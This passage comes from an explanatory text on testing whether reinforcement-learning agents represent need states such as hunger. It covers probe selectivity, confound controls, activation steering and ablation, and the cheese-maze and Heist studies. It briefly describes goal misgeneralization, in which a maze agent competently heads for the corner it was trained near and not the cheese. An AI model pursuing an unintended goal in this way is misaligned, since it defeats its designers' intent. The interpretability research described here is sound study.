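The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point in accuracy but lost most of its selectivity. Selectivity can also distinguish networks on which probes are about equally accurate. Linear probes were 96.6% accurate on the second layer of ELMo, a trained language model, and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network that processed the same word vectors, but their selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. The probes on the untrained network seem to have relied more on recognizing individual words. When selectivity is low, the information may still be present, but as Barez and colleagues put it, one can't tell whether the probe relied on spurious features.

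For the forager, grid squares can take the place of words. The experimenter gives each square a made-up energy level, keeps it fixed across episodes with the same layout, and trains a second probe to predict it. If this probe does as well as the real one, the real one may be detecting the forager's location, such as a far corner it usually reaches hungry. The labels have to stay fixed because redrawing them at every step would leave nothing to memorize, and every probe would look selective.

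### A task whose hidden state is always known

*When Does Reward Teach State?*, by the independent researcher James Allchin, combines several of these checks. Its agents steer a *hidden automaton*, a simple machine that moves between a few states according to fixed rules. Each step produces a symbol, chosen by the agent about half the time and at random otherwise. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it receives a reward of 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent is rewarded if the final number is even.

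Energy is similar for a forager without a gauge. The forager never sees its energy, but if it knows how much it started with, it could work out its current level from what has happened so far.

Allchin calls the study's corrected accuracy score, introduced earlier, *recovery*:

recovery = (accuracy − majority rate) / (1 − majority rate)

The majority rate is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Suppose the experimenter sorts the forager's energy into high, medium and low, and the forager spends 60%, 30% and 10% of its time in these bands. If a probe on the hidden state is 88% accurate, its recovery is (0.88 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.70. If the observation baseline is 72% accurate, its recovery is 0.30, and the probe's gain over the baseline is 0.40. A probe on an untrained network that receives the same observations might be 76% accurate, a recovery of 0.40. Training would then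 account for 0.30 of the 0.40 gain, and having a hidden state would account for the other 0.10.

In Allchin's tasks, a recurrent network trained directly to report the state did so perfectly, even on sequences four times longer than those in training. So when a probe recovered the state poorly after reinforcement learning, the agent had failed to learn a state that the network could represent. On the parity task, agents trained with a weak algorithm earned 66% of the best possible reward, about the same as random play, and the probe was barely better than always guessing the most common state. Five times more training didn't help. On a task that involved counting in threes, the extra training raised reward from 51% to 95% of the optimum, and the probe improved too.

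Allchin then tested a stronger algorithm on 153 new automata and counted a recovery below 0.5 as a failure. The agents failed on 86 of the 103 *permutation automata* and 20 of the 50 others. In a permutation automaton, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. The higher failure rate may be because the final state of a permutation automaton always depends on its earlier states, so later random symbols can hide the effect of an early choice on the final reward. In parity, a single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, so the reward gives no information about what the agent did before that symbol.

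The forager's energy has a ceiling, so it does not have this structure. A forager at 8 and one at 9 can both be at 9 after a meal, and what happened earlier then no longer matters. This makes energy more likely to be learned than parity, though the 40% failure rate among the other automata is still a concern.

When Allchin fitted probes to random play, 102 of the 106 failures remained and ten more appeared. In those ten cases, the agents had visited the states unevenly, which had made their probes look better. On a task that involved counting in fives, recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26. Reporting both scores therefore makes sense for the forager too.

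High reward without the state was rare. Agents earned at least 85% of the best possible reward in only 2 of the 106 failures. This is weak evidence that good foragers don't rely on shortcuts, but the automaton tasks offered few shortcuts, whereas a forager with a gauge can use it as an excellent one.

On one task, the probe's accuracy was 62 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common state, but the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward. To test whether agents used the state that the probe read, Allchin edited the activations along the probe's direction and checked whether the preferred action changed to the one that the automaton's rules predicted. In seven networks whose training had included predicting the state, the action changed as predicted in 32–68% of cases, compared with 0–21% for random edits of the same size. In five networks trained only for reward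 on another task, it did so in 4–47% of cases, compared with 4–7% for random edits, and two of the five were no better than random. These automata have at most 20 states, and most have far fewer, so it is unclear how far the percentages apply to richer games.

### Predicted reward

A probe can pass every check so far and still be reading the network's value estimate, which also tends to fall as food runs out.

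Probing a network that only chooses actions might avoid this. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value estimates in such a network, using agents that played Pong. They mostly studied an agent with separate networks for the policy and the value function. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a position worth 0.6 to one player is worth −0.6 to the other. They trained a probe without labels by giving it each moment from both players' sides and requiring its two outputs to sum to zero, with an extra loss term to stop it from always outputting 0.

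This probe found the value estimate in the value network's last layer. In the policy network, it instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching, since these also reverse when the players swap places. A supervised probe trained on the value network's outputs did find value in the policy network, but the evidence is weak because Dumas and colleagues judged the probes on example games and did not measure their accuracy. The value network also rated most positions as about even until the ball had passed the paddle, so the supervised probe had little to predict.

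There is better evidence that separating the networks helps. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that separate policy networks tend to specialize in information relevant to actions, while separate value networks tend to specialize in information about value and how the environment changes. Lin and colleagues found a similar division in ramping units, whose activity rises or falls steadily over an interval. In a forager, this activity could easily be mistaken for growing hunger. Among agents that learned the task, ramping units were common in the value pathway and almost absent from the policy pathway, but many agents with separate pathways did not learn it.

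If one recurrent layer carries information about both energy and value, as in ForageWorld, the experimenter can look for moments when one is high and the other is low. For example, a forager with an energy of 3 may have a value of 8 beside a rich food patch, while a forager with an energy of 8 may have a value of only 4 beside a predator. A probe that reads energy should give a lower reading beside the food than beside the predator, and a probe that reads value should give a higher one.

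### The next action

A forager that is about to eat is usually hungry, so a probe for energy level may instead detect the upcoming action. Neuroscientists have had a similar problem when studying *action values*, the rewards that an animal expects from each available action. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that standard tests can mistake neurons that encode the probability of a choice for neurons that encode action values, even if the animal learns without computing action values.

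The experimenter can restrict the probe's test to moments when hungry and full foragers take the same next action, such as walking straight ahead in a corridor. This is a good way to test whether the network tracks energy. But it would be a mistake to require a need state to pass the same test, because a need state ought to predict what the forager does next.

### Elapsed time

A forager that starts with full energy loses it at a fixed rate until its first meal, so until then a probe could predict its energy perfectly from elapsed time alone. Elapsed time is also easy to decode from recurrent networks. Lin and colleagues could decode it even during a delay whose length did not matter to the task. When the task was to compare two durations, they decoded time as accurately on the agent's incorrect trials as on its correct ones.

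Energy also changes slowly, and two unrelated quantities that both change slowly will often appear correlated. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and compared them with action values from an unrelated learning task. A standard test classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, against an expected false positive rate of just under 10%. The same test also detected 42% of simulated neurons that did encode action values. When they applied a stricter test to real recordings in which earlier work had found action-value neurons, they detected none. A follow-up study, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, also reports that slow changes in both quantities make a genuine correlation hard to demonstrate.

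One safeguard is to pair the activations from each episode with the energy levels from a different episode, then refit and score the probe. If 12 of 999 such mismatched pairings score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. If energy falls in a similar way at the start of every episode, a probe can partly predict it from elapsed time. This raises the scores of the mismatched pairings too, so the comparison also accounts for elapsed time.

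*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls more directly for position in a sequence. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this second control, so they were using more than position.

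An experimenter can likewise shuffle the forager's energy levels among moments with the same step number. This works only if energy at a given step varies between episodes. Starting episodes at random energy levels would ensure that, but a forager without a gauge can't know its starting level. The environment should therefore show the gauge on the first step and then hide it.

### Removing the confounds one at a time

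Conditional probing can control for all three confounds at once by adding each to the baseline. The figures below are illustrative and use the forager's three energy bands, with a majority rate of 60%. For simplicity, accuracy with the activations stays at 90%.

| What the baseline probe receives | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with activations added | Gain in recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 72% | 90% | 0.45 |
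| The above and the value estimate | 78% | 90% | 0.30 |
| The above and the action probabilities | 80% | 90% | 0.25 |
| The above and the step number | 82% | 90% | 0.20 |
| The above and the time since the last meal | 86% | 90% | 0.10 |

The baseline in the last row includes time since the last meal, which a forager without a gauge would use to track its energy, so it removes part of the ability being tested. The remaining 0.10 must come from something else, probably a record of how full the last meal left the forager. For example, if two foragers ate 20 steps ago and their meals brought them to energies of 9 and 5, they now have 7 and 3. Unlike a network that tracked energy, one that recorded only the time since the last meal would not distinguish them.

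### When the probe finds nothing

A low score can be misleading too. Suppose two activations are each either +1 or −1, and the forager's energy is low when they match and high when they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, each activation is uncorrelated with energy and no weighted sum does better than guessing, but the product of the two always identifies the energy level. A nonlinear probe could find this code, though with lower selectivity. In Allchin's study, adding a hidden layer to the probe made little difference, as it still failed on 103 of the 106 automata on which the linear probe had failed.

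Information may also be spread over several steps. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) probes networks that learn to predict how a simulated environment will change. It uses a linear probe, a nonlinear probe and, for one model that works from images, a nonlinear probe on three consecutive sets of activations. An experimenter studying a foraging agent could try these probes in the same order before concluding that the agent's activations don't encode its energy level.

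A probe on activations cannot find a preference that never varies. Suppose a forager's eagerness for food is 0.5 × (9 − gauge). At a gauge reading of 3, the forager's eagerness is also 3, and a probe could decode that eagerness because it changes from moment to moment. The 0.5 is a weight that stays the same throughout the data, so a probe has nothing to predict. Yet changing it to 1 would double the forager's eagerness at every energy level.

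The second half of the Craftax experiment suggests that preferences can lie in the weights. After steering failed, the researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on new rewards, with a penalty for changing the weights. Some copies earned reward only for killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons. Others earned it for making torches or arrows, gathering coal, iron, stone or wood, or placing stone on water or lava. The researcher then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights were enough for it to match the retrained copy on the new reward.

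The transplants for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons shared many weights, as one might expect of similar tasks. Training for the same reward in differently generated worlds also changed many of the same weights. When the researcher transplanted the weights for two rewards at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

The researcher thinks the agent has goal-specific reflexes, learned responses that become active in the right circumstances, and that the transplants strengthen some of them. On this view, the agent has no general planner with a slot for the current goal, and the method offers no obvious way to give it a goal unlike those it encountered in training. The researcher calls the evidence inconclusive, and one gap is that the transplanted values came from new training. The experiment therefore shows how few weights need to change to create a preference, but it doesn't necessarily show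 where the original agent stored its own preferences.

The experiment also did not test hunger, although agents in this game get much of their food by killing cows. An agent rewarded for every cow it kills has a reason to hunt whether it is starving or full. To learn whether the transplant had strengthened a need, the researcher would have to vary the agent's food level and check whether the extra hunting was greatest when food was low.

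## Changing the representation and watching the behaviour

The Craftax transplants changed the agent's weights, which altered how it responded to everything from then on. Editing activations is more selective, because the experimenter can make the change at a single step and stop at any time. The experimenter can then run the same forager from the same square with and without the change to its internal energy reading.

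### Four kinds of edit

The simplest edit is to set a unit's activation by hand. If one unit in the example forager's network is highly active when energy is low, the experimenter can hold it at that level while the forager is full and see whether the forager leaves for food. This requires knowing which unit to change and what activation would be normal for it.

In resampling, the experimenter records the network's activations on one observation and substitutes some of them into its run on another, which removes the need to choose replacement values. To test whether a group of units represents the forager's energy, the experimenter would record their activations when energy is 2 and insert them when it is 6. As a control, the experimenter would insert activations from another moment when energy was also 6 but the surroundings were different. If the units affect behavior only by representing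 energy, the first substitution should change the forager's actions and the second should not.

The third edit is activation steering, described earlier, which adds a vector v at strength α:

h̃ = h + αv

If v is the mean activation at low energy minus the mean at high energy, an α of 1 shifts the activations toward hunger by the average gap between a full forager and a hungry one, and a negative α shifts them toward fullness. Researchers steer language models in the same way, including with vectors for emotions.

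The fourth edit removes a direction, to test whether the network depends on it. If u is a vector of length 1 along that direction, then

h̃ = h − (h·u)u

In the first worked example, the three activations were 1.2, 0.9 and −0.7, and the probe had weights 2, 1 and −1 and a constant of 2. Removing the probe's direction leaves activations of about −0.13, 0.23 and −0.03. The probe then gives 2 whatever the forager's true energy, because only the constant is left. Since 2 is a low energy level, this edit may make the forager permanently hungry instead of indifferent to its energy. It is safer to move the activations along u until the probe gives its average reading. If the forager's food-seeking depends on this direction, it should then eat about as often at an energy of 2 as at 8.

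Timing matters for all four. In a forager with a gauge, the next observation restores the true reading, so the experimenter has to repeat the edit at every step. In a recurrent network, a single edit to the hidden state may last for many steps or fade immediately. The network may also hold a second copy of the energy level elsewhere, so removing one copy could leave behaviour unchanged.

### Fair comparisons

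Almost any large enough edit to an agent's activations changes its behaviour, so researchers usually compare the steering vector with random vectors of the same length. If the steering vector changes behaviour much more, the effect depends on its direction as well as its length.

That is still a modest conclusion, because many random directions may have almost no effect on the actions. A stricter control uses a random vector that changes the action probabilities *as much as* the steering vector does. *Policy Gradient Steering* measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

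KL = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / p̃(a)]

Here p(a) is the original probability of action a and p̃(a) the probability after steering. If the forager would eat or walk on with probability 0.5 each, and steering changes this to 0.8 and 0.2, the KL is about 0.22. For small changes, the strength needed to reach a chosen KL, ε, is roughly

α = √(2ε / c)

where c measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to movement along the vector. With ε = 0.1, a vector with c = 5 needs a strength of 0.2, while one with c = 0.05 needs a strength of 2. The weaker vector has to be ten times as strong to change the actions by the same amount. If both then disturb the forager equally but only one sends it to food, the difference lies in the kind of change and not its size.

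The experimenter should also try several intervention strengths, both to test scalability and because an effect that appears only at extreme strengths may come from activations that the network never normally produces. If the experimenter picks the strength that works best, they should pick it using one set of situations and report the result on another.

Finally, the agent must still be able to play the game after the change. A forager that walks into walls will eat less even if it seeks food as much as before. One can check whether it still takes short paths, avoids the predator and drinks when its water is low.

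### An agent that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, October 2023) applied most of these edits to one agent. Its network had 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image in small patches, and it had no memory. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes, for a reward of 10. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent competently pursues something its designers did not intend.

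Mini and colleagues first looked for a pattern in these choices. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separated at some point, which they called the *decision square*. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. Predictions were right 82.4% of the time when they were based on the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and both the straight-line and walking distances from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was generally more likely to go for cheese that was close.

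An efficient agent would ignore straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues infer that visual closeness to the cheese prompts the agent to pursue it. The evidence is thin, because leaving out straight-line distance only lowered accuracy to 81.7%.

They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. They looked at pictures of the channels and found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was.

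To test whether the agent used these channels, Mini and colleagues resampled them, replacing the 11 channels' values in 200 mazes with values from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behavior mainly through the location of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

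A further control replaced 11 other channels, chosen at random. The figures are the change in action probabilities, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese in the other maze mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels. The changes were small, partly because the average included corridors where the agent had little to decide. The cheese-tracking channels also had more effect than the random ones when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, possibly because the team had already selected channels with large effects.

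Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of the channels to 5.5 by hand, as if the cheese were at the corresponding point in the maze. The agent often went to that point and ignored the real cheese. The researchers had tuned this value on a single maze, but it worked in many others.

The edits controlled the agent only partially. To measure their effect, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities for each correct step toward the target. On 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, an agent has only a 1.3% chance of completing a 10-step path without a wrong move, although it may still arrive after a detour. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The edits worked best for targets near the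 route to the top right.

### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by running the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the agent at its starting square:

cheese vector = h(with cheese) − h(without cheese)

They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step. At the starting square, this must give the activations for the maze without cheese, because h(with) − [h(with) − h(without)] = h(without). Elsewhere in the maze, the activations are different, so the subtraction isn't guaranteed to work. In 100 mazes, it greatly reduced the probability of heading for the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector had no effect. Adding random numbers of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent instead of making it ignore the cheese.

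The researchers made a second vector for the top-right corner by opening a path to the extreme corner of a maze and subtracting the original maze's activations from those for the changed maze. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make this less likely. Subtracting the first vector while adding the second made the agent both ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

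The cheese vector probably stopped the agent from seeing the cheese, rather than lowering its appetite for it. In several mazes, the agent behaved exactly as it did when the picture contained no cheese. A vector computed in one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a lowered appetite should reduce the pursuit of cheese anywhere.

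This would also explain why addition failed. If the network already represents the cheese clearly, a stronger signal in the same place may have no effect. A greater appetite, however, should have made the agent leave its route for cheese it would otherwise have passed. Hiding the cheese can't be the full explanation, because in a few mazes the steered agent behaved differently from one in a maze without cheese.

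A maze with two pieces of cheese would be a more direct test. If the vector hides the piece at the location it was derived from, the agent should go to the other piece. If it lowers the agent's appetite, the agent should lose interest in both. The same test would work for the example forager, using two patches of food.

The top-right vector looks more like a change in motivation. It often worked in other mazes, and Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the "priority" of going to the corner. But they made the vector by adding an open path to the picture, so it may only convey that such a path exists. More simply, the vector could also just make "up" and "right" more likely, which would often bring the agent closer to the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the same network, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer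 indicate which way to go, and that they often show the way to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. One could test this simpler explanation on squares where the way to the corner starts by going down or left.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels in terms of goals and motivation, calling them part of a "goal-motivation circuit". They describe editing the channels as using the network's "internal motivational API", a set of controls for what it pursues. There is a good case for this language. Any motivation in a network has to consist of ordinary calculations, and a signal that marks a place and draws the agent there is surely part of how it seeks cheese. After the experimenter moves the signal, the network finds its own way to the new place, so the edit does more than trigger a particular turn.

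But a need state concerns wanting food, not knowing where it is, and the edited channels seem to carry the location. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's earlier blog post, similarly describes them as passing on information about where the cheese is.

A variable appetite would also have been of little use to this agent, because it never grew hungry, the cheese was always worth the same reward, and the episode ended as soon as the agent reached it. A constant preference can be stored in the weights, and as explained earlier, comparing activations would not reveal it. So the study is poor evidence that trained agents lack need states, though it does show that an edit to what an agent perceives could easily be mistaken for an edit to what it wants.

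### An agent with four targets

In Heist, a game from the same collection as the mazes, the agent's target changes during an episode. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. Researchers trained a small network to do this and then tested it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one item in each arm. The agent could take any item first, but it took the blue key first in about 93% of runs.

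A very crude edit, adding the same number to every activation in a layer, redirected the agent. Adding 4.8 in a late convolutional layer made the agent take the green key first in 94% of runs. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. Vectors computed for particular items, as in the maze study, worked much less well. At extreme strengths the agent more often collected nothing, but it could generally still find its way.

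The researchers think that raising all the activations in this layer gave the agent a false record of its progress, rather than increasing a desire for green keys. Average activations in the layer rose each time the agent collected an item. In one channel, the average climbed from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. On their account, the edit therefore made the network's state resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one comes next.

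The explanation does not cover the red key, which normally comes last but which the agent took when its activations were *lower*. In an earlier layer, the red key was the first choice in 75% of runs after the researchers added just 0.3. The agent's pursuit of an item does not simply increase along a single scale, and an experimenter who tried only one strength in one layer would not have noticed this.

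A second edit set the activations for chosen parts of the maze to zero, which is within the network's normal range. The agent then avoided those parts and went to the remaining one. It still avoided the same parts after the researchers shuffled the items, so these activations, like the cheese channels, seem to mark places.

The network represented its current target in some form, since a probe on one layer identified it with 99.3% accuracy. But the same channels were active for all four items, at different levels, rather than a separate channel for each. Hunger and thirst in the example forager could share units in this way, and a search for a "hunger unit" would then find nothing even if the forager had both needs.

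### A variable that probes could read but not control

Information that a probe reads easily can be hard to use for steering. Cao's *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026) studied two agents in a 9-by-7 grid, each of which had to reach a goal at the end of one of three corridors. Each agent was given its own goal but had to infer its partner's from the partner's movements, and both were penalised if they collided. The network was a modified version of the one Bush and colleagues studied in Sokoban.

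At the start of an episode, a probe on one agent's activations predicted which corridor the partner would take at about chance. After four steps it was right 75.5% of the time, and after five its F1 score was 0.90. Cao reports no observation baseline, so some of this improvement may reflect where the partner was standing by then.

Cao next added each probe direction to the agent's activations, scaled to match their size. This slightly shifted the action probabilities at that step, but only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random one, 1.35 times as large. The agent's behavior over the rest of the episode did not change. Steering along probe directions had also failed with the Craftax agent in *Searching for Goals*.

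Cao's main explanation is the mismatch mentioned earlier between the best direction for reading a variable and the direction the rest of the network uses. Suppose two of the example forager's activations follow its energy. The first equals the energy exactly, and the second equals the energy plus random error. A probe will put all its weight on the first. If the later layers use only the second, steering along the probe's direction will do nothing, even though the forager uses its energy level. The difference in means would work better here. Between energies of 8 and 2, both activations fall by about 6 on average, so steering with that difference changes both. But the difference also includes anything else that varies between hungry and full moments, such as how much food is in view.

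Cao's result has other possible explanations. The agent could still see its partner, so later observations may have corrected the false information. It also had a fixed goal, so knowing the partner's corridor may have affected when it moved more than where it went. A test of a need state can fail for the same reason if the experimenter chooses a situation in which hungry and full agents should act the same way.

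Cao also points out that the two agents shared one set of weights, so the readable "intent" may be partly an artifact of what the network encodes about its own behaviour.

An attempt to repeat the work in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, was even harder to interpret. Adding a vector for "dish" to one agent's activations lowered the team's score by 20 points. The network encoded the whole kitchen in 64 numbers with no map-like layout, and Cao could not tell whether the edit had made the agent focus too much on dishes or had only disrupted its processing.

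### Vectors that miss the decision

*Policy Gradient Steering* (July 2026) begins with a failure of the standard steering method in a very simple setting. An agent could reach a goal by an upper or a lower route, and it took the upper one 43% of the time. The standard method averages the activations over runs that took the upper route, subtracts the average over runs that took the lower one, and adds the difference to the agent's activations. The agent then took the upper route 41% of the time, compared with 45% for a random vector.

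The agent had no memory, and at the fork it received the same observation whichever way it was about to go. Its activations there were therefore identical, and their difference was zero. The runs differed only after the choice, so the averaged vector described the two routes rather than the decision between them.

A hunger vector computed by comparing runs in which the forager ate with runs in which it did not might only represent being near food. Comparing the forager at low and high energy on the same square avoids this problem, because its gauge reading or hidden state already differs before it chooses.

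The paper's own method starts from the actions:

v = average of (G − b) × ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

The last factor is the change in activations that would most quickly raise the probability of the action the agent took. G is the reward that followed under a new rule that rewards the upper route, and b is a typical reward for comparison. The vector therefore adds the changes for actions that led to the upper route and subtracts those for actions that led to the lower one. With this vector, the agent took the upper route 82% of the time. A vector in the opposite direction raised its use of the lower route from 57% to 83%. When the agent favored the upper route, its average path to the goal grew only from 4.36 to 4.54 steps, so it could still navigate well.

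However, this agent almost certainly had no prior representation of a preference between routes, since its training rewarded only reaching the goal. The method searches for any change that produces the behavior and will often find one. As the paper acknowledges, an effect on behavior does not by itself establish what a vector means. A vector fitted by rewarding the forager for eating could probably make even a purely reflexive forager eat more, so such a vector would still have to pass the test in new contexts.

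In the chess experiments, the researchers took a network that imitates human players and fitted one vector for each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles per tactic. When they applied the vectors together, the improvement on each tactic was at least about one and a half times as large as with its own vector alone. The vectors therefore help with one another's puzzles, perhaps because all three push the network toward tactical moves in general. If vectors for hunger and thirst reinforced each other like this, a general drive would be a more likely explanation than two separate needs.

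In a football simulation, a steering vector fitted using a reward for completed passes raised the average number from 6 to about 30 per match in a team that normally pressed its opponents. A random vector that changed the action probabilities by about the same amount left the average near 6. The steered team's average goal difference fell from +0.2 to −0.4, but results varied too much between matches to tell whether it was playing worse. In another team, which already passed a lot, a vector fitted by the same procedure reduced completed passes from 70 to 28, so a procedure that works on one agent may not work on another.

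### Equal behavior, unequal resistance

An agent can behave equally well in two situations but be easier to steer in one. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained about a hundred networks to find cheese placed anywhere in an open 11-by-11 grid. The trained agents took nearly the shortest path to the cheese from every side.

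The researchers recorded the activations h with the cheese on one side of the agent, then moved the cheese to the mirror-image position and recorded the new activations h′. They added a growing fraction s of the difference:

h̃ = h + s(h′ − h)

At s = 1, the activations are exactly those for the moved cheese, so the agent should turn around. The threshold of interest is the smallest s at which the agent's preferred action stops leading toward the real cheese. If the network handled all four directions the same way, this threshold would be the same for each.

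It was not. In most of the networks, one or two directions stood out on a separate measure called *susceptibility*, which estimates how much the complexity of part of a network would change if training started more often from a given situation. In a late layer, the steering threshold for those directions was higher by 0.076 on average, and it was higher in 76% of the 79 networks tested. In the first layer, it was slightly lower.

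Uneven training made the differences larger. In another set of networks, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about half of the training episodes. These agents were harder to steer away from going left or up, the directions they had practiced most. By the end of training, the gap was 0.25 in networks where susceptibility had distinguished those directions and 0.17 in networks where it had not, so susceptibility only partly predicts resistance to steering.

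The two measures also diverged over time. In the evenly trained networks, susceptibility identified special directions in 80 of 101 cases early on but in only 2 of 97 at the end. The directions identified early were still harder to steer at the end, by 0.127. Elliott and colleagues do not know why, and they studied only one small environment.

An experimenter could mistake a representation of need for a reflex if some actions take a stronger intervention to trigger than others. Suppose the example forager needs a hunger vector of strength 0.8 to leave for food on its left, where it usually found food in training, and 1.2 to leave for food on its right. An experimenter who tests only at a strength of 1 will see it go left but not right, and may conclude that the vector means "turn left". At a strength of 1.5, the forager would go to food on either side. The experimenter therefore needs to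 test a range of strengths in every situation and report the threshold for each.

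## Testing whether one state drives behaviour across contexts

An experimenter can make a forager hungry in several ways, give it several ways to get food, and tabulate the results. If one internal state drives all the food-seeking, the results should follow a particular pattern. This reasoning comes from psychologists who studied thirst in rats.

### Nine links or six

The psychologists treated a drive as an *intervening variable*, which stands between what the experimenter does to an animal and what the animal then does. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* describes how the experimenter establishes a drive by withholding food or water for a set number of hours, and measures it through behavior such as running or pressing a bar.

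In 1959 Neal Miller gave an argument for when such a variable is worth assuming. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. The experimenter can then measure how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water, or how much bitter quinine the water must contain before it stops drinking. Linking each cause separately to each measure takes nine links, while linking them through a single thirst state takes six, three leading into it and three leading out. With two causes and two measures, both approaches take four links, so assuming a single state is no simpler.

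Miller also found that measures of thirst did not always agree. This is some evidence against a single variable, but it is not decisive, because each measure also depends on other things. In Baltz and colleagues' study, hungrier mice immediately licked more sugar solution, but they pressed a lever more for it only after tasting it in that hungrier state. Measures of hunger can therefore disagree even when the animal is hungry.

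### Whether the shorter list is the better one

An explanation that needs fewer links isn't obviously more likely to be true. Elliott Sober (2018) argues in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* that whether the evidence favors a common cause over separate causes depends on further assumptions about the case.

Sober's main example is the dispute over whether chimpanzees form beliefs about what others see. *Snipping or Editing?*, a discussion of Sober's account, explains that both sides claim simplicity. One side says that such beliefs unify many behaviors that would otherwise each need a rule. The other says that the rules are enough, so one can snip out the extra step between what the chimpanzee observes and what it does.

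Sober answers that the two sides have different diagrams in mind. If researchers record only how often one stimulus leads to one response, they can't tell from the data whether a variable lies in between. If they record two responses to the stimulus, they may be able to distinguish a common inner cause from two separate links. An earlier paper, *Black box inference* (1998), proposes an empirical procedure for comparing models with and without intervening variables, and applies it to a conditioning experiment and to chimpanzees.

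The comparison requires a way to trade simplicity against fit. Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard statistical score:

score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of parameters estimated from the data. A model with more parameters will fit the existing data better, partly by fitting chance patterns, and the penalty corrects for this. In Sober's chimpanzee example, a model with one belief about what a rival has seen has two parameters, while a model with separate beliefs about barriers and bystanders has six. The larger model therefore scores better only if its log-likelihood is more than 4 higher.

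Miller's tally of links needs correcting because AIC counts parameters, not causes. If all nine separate links had the same strength, one parameter would describe them, and the nine-link model would be extremely simple. Miller's argument works only if each link can have its own strength.

AIC also estimates how well a model will predict new data, and Sober notes that a model known to be false can sometimes be expected to predict better than a true one. So a good AIC score for a model with a common variable would not establish that the variable exists. *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) also objects that Sober's approach does not adequately answer skeptics about chimpanzee mindreading.

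Someone studying a network is in a better position than either side, because the experimenter can reach in and change the supposed variable.

### The table for a forager

Give the example forager a recurrent network and a gauge that the environment blanked for random stretches of training. The experimenter now has three ways to make it hungrier:

- let time pass without food while the gauge is blank
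- make the gauge show less energy than the forager has
- add a hunger vector to its activations

The three measures are whether the forager approaches food in view, returns to a patch it remembers but can't see, and crosses a predator's area to reach food.

The formula for Δ given earlier compares probabilities, but a behavior that is already common has little room to increase. Comparing *log-odds* avoids most of this problem. If the probability of a behavior is p, its log-odds are log[p/(1 − p)]. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 69%, but raises a probability of 90% only to 95%. The same intervention on the forager can therefore produce either increase, depending on how likely the behavior already was.

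These illustrative numbers are changes in log-odds:

| Manipulation | Approach visible food | Return to remembered patch | Cross predator's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without food | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Edited gauge | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Edited activation | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Every number in the second row is twice the one above it in the first, and every number in the third row is 1.5 times the one in the first. A table whose rows are all multiples of one pattern has *rank one*. Each entry is then a product:

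change = aᵢ × bⱼ

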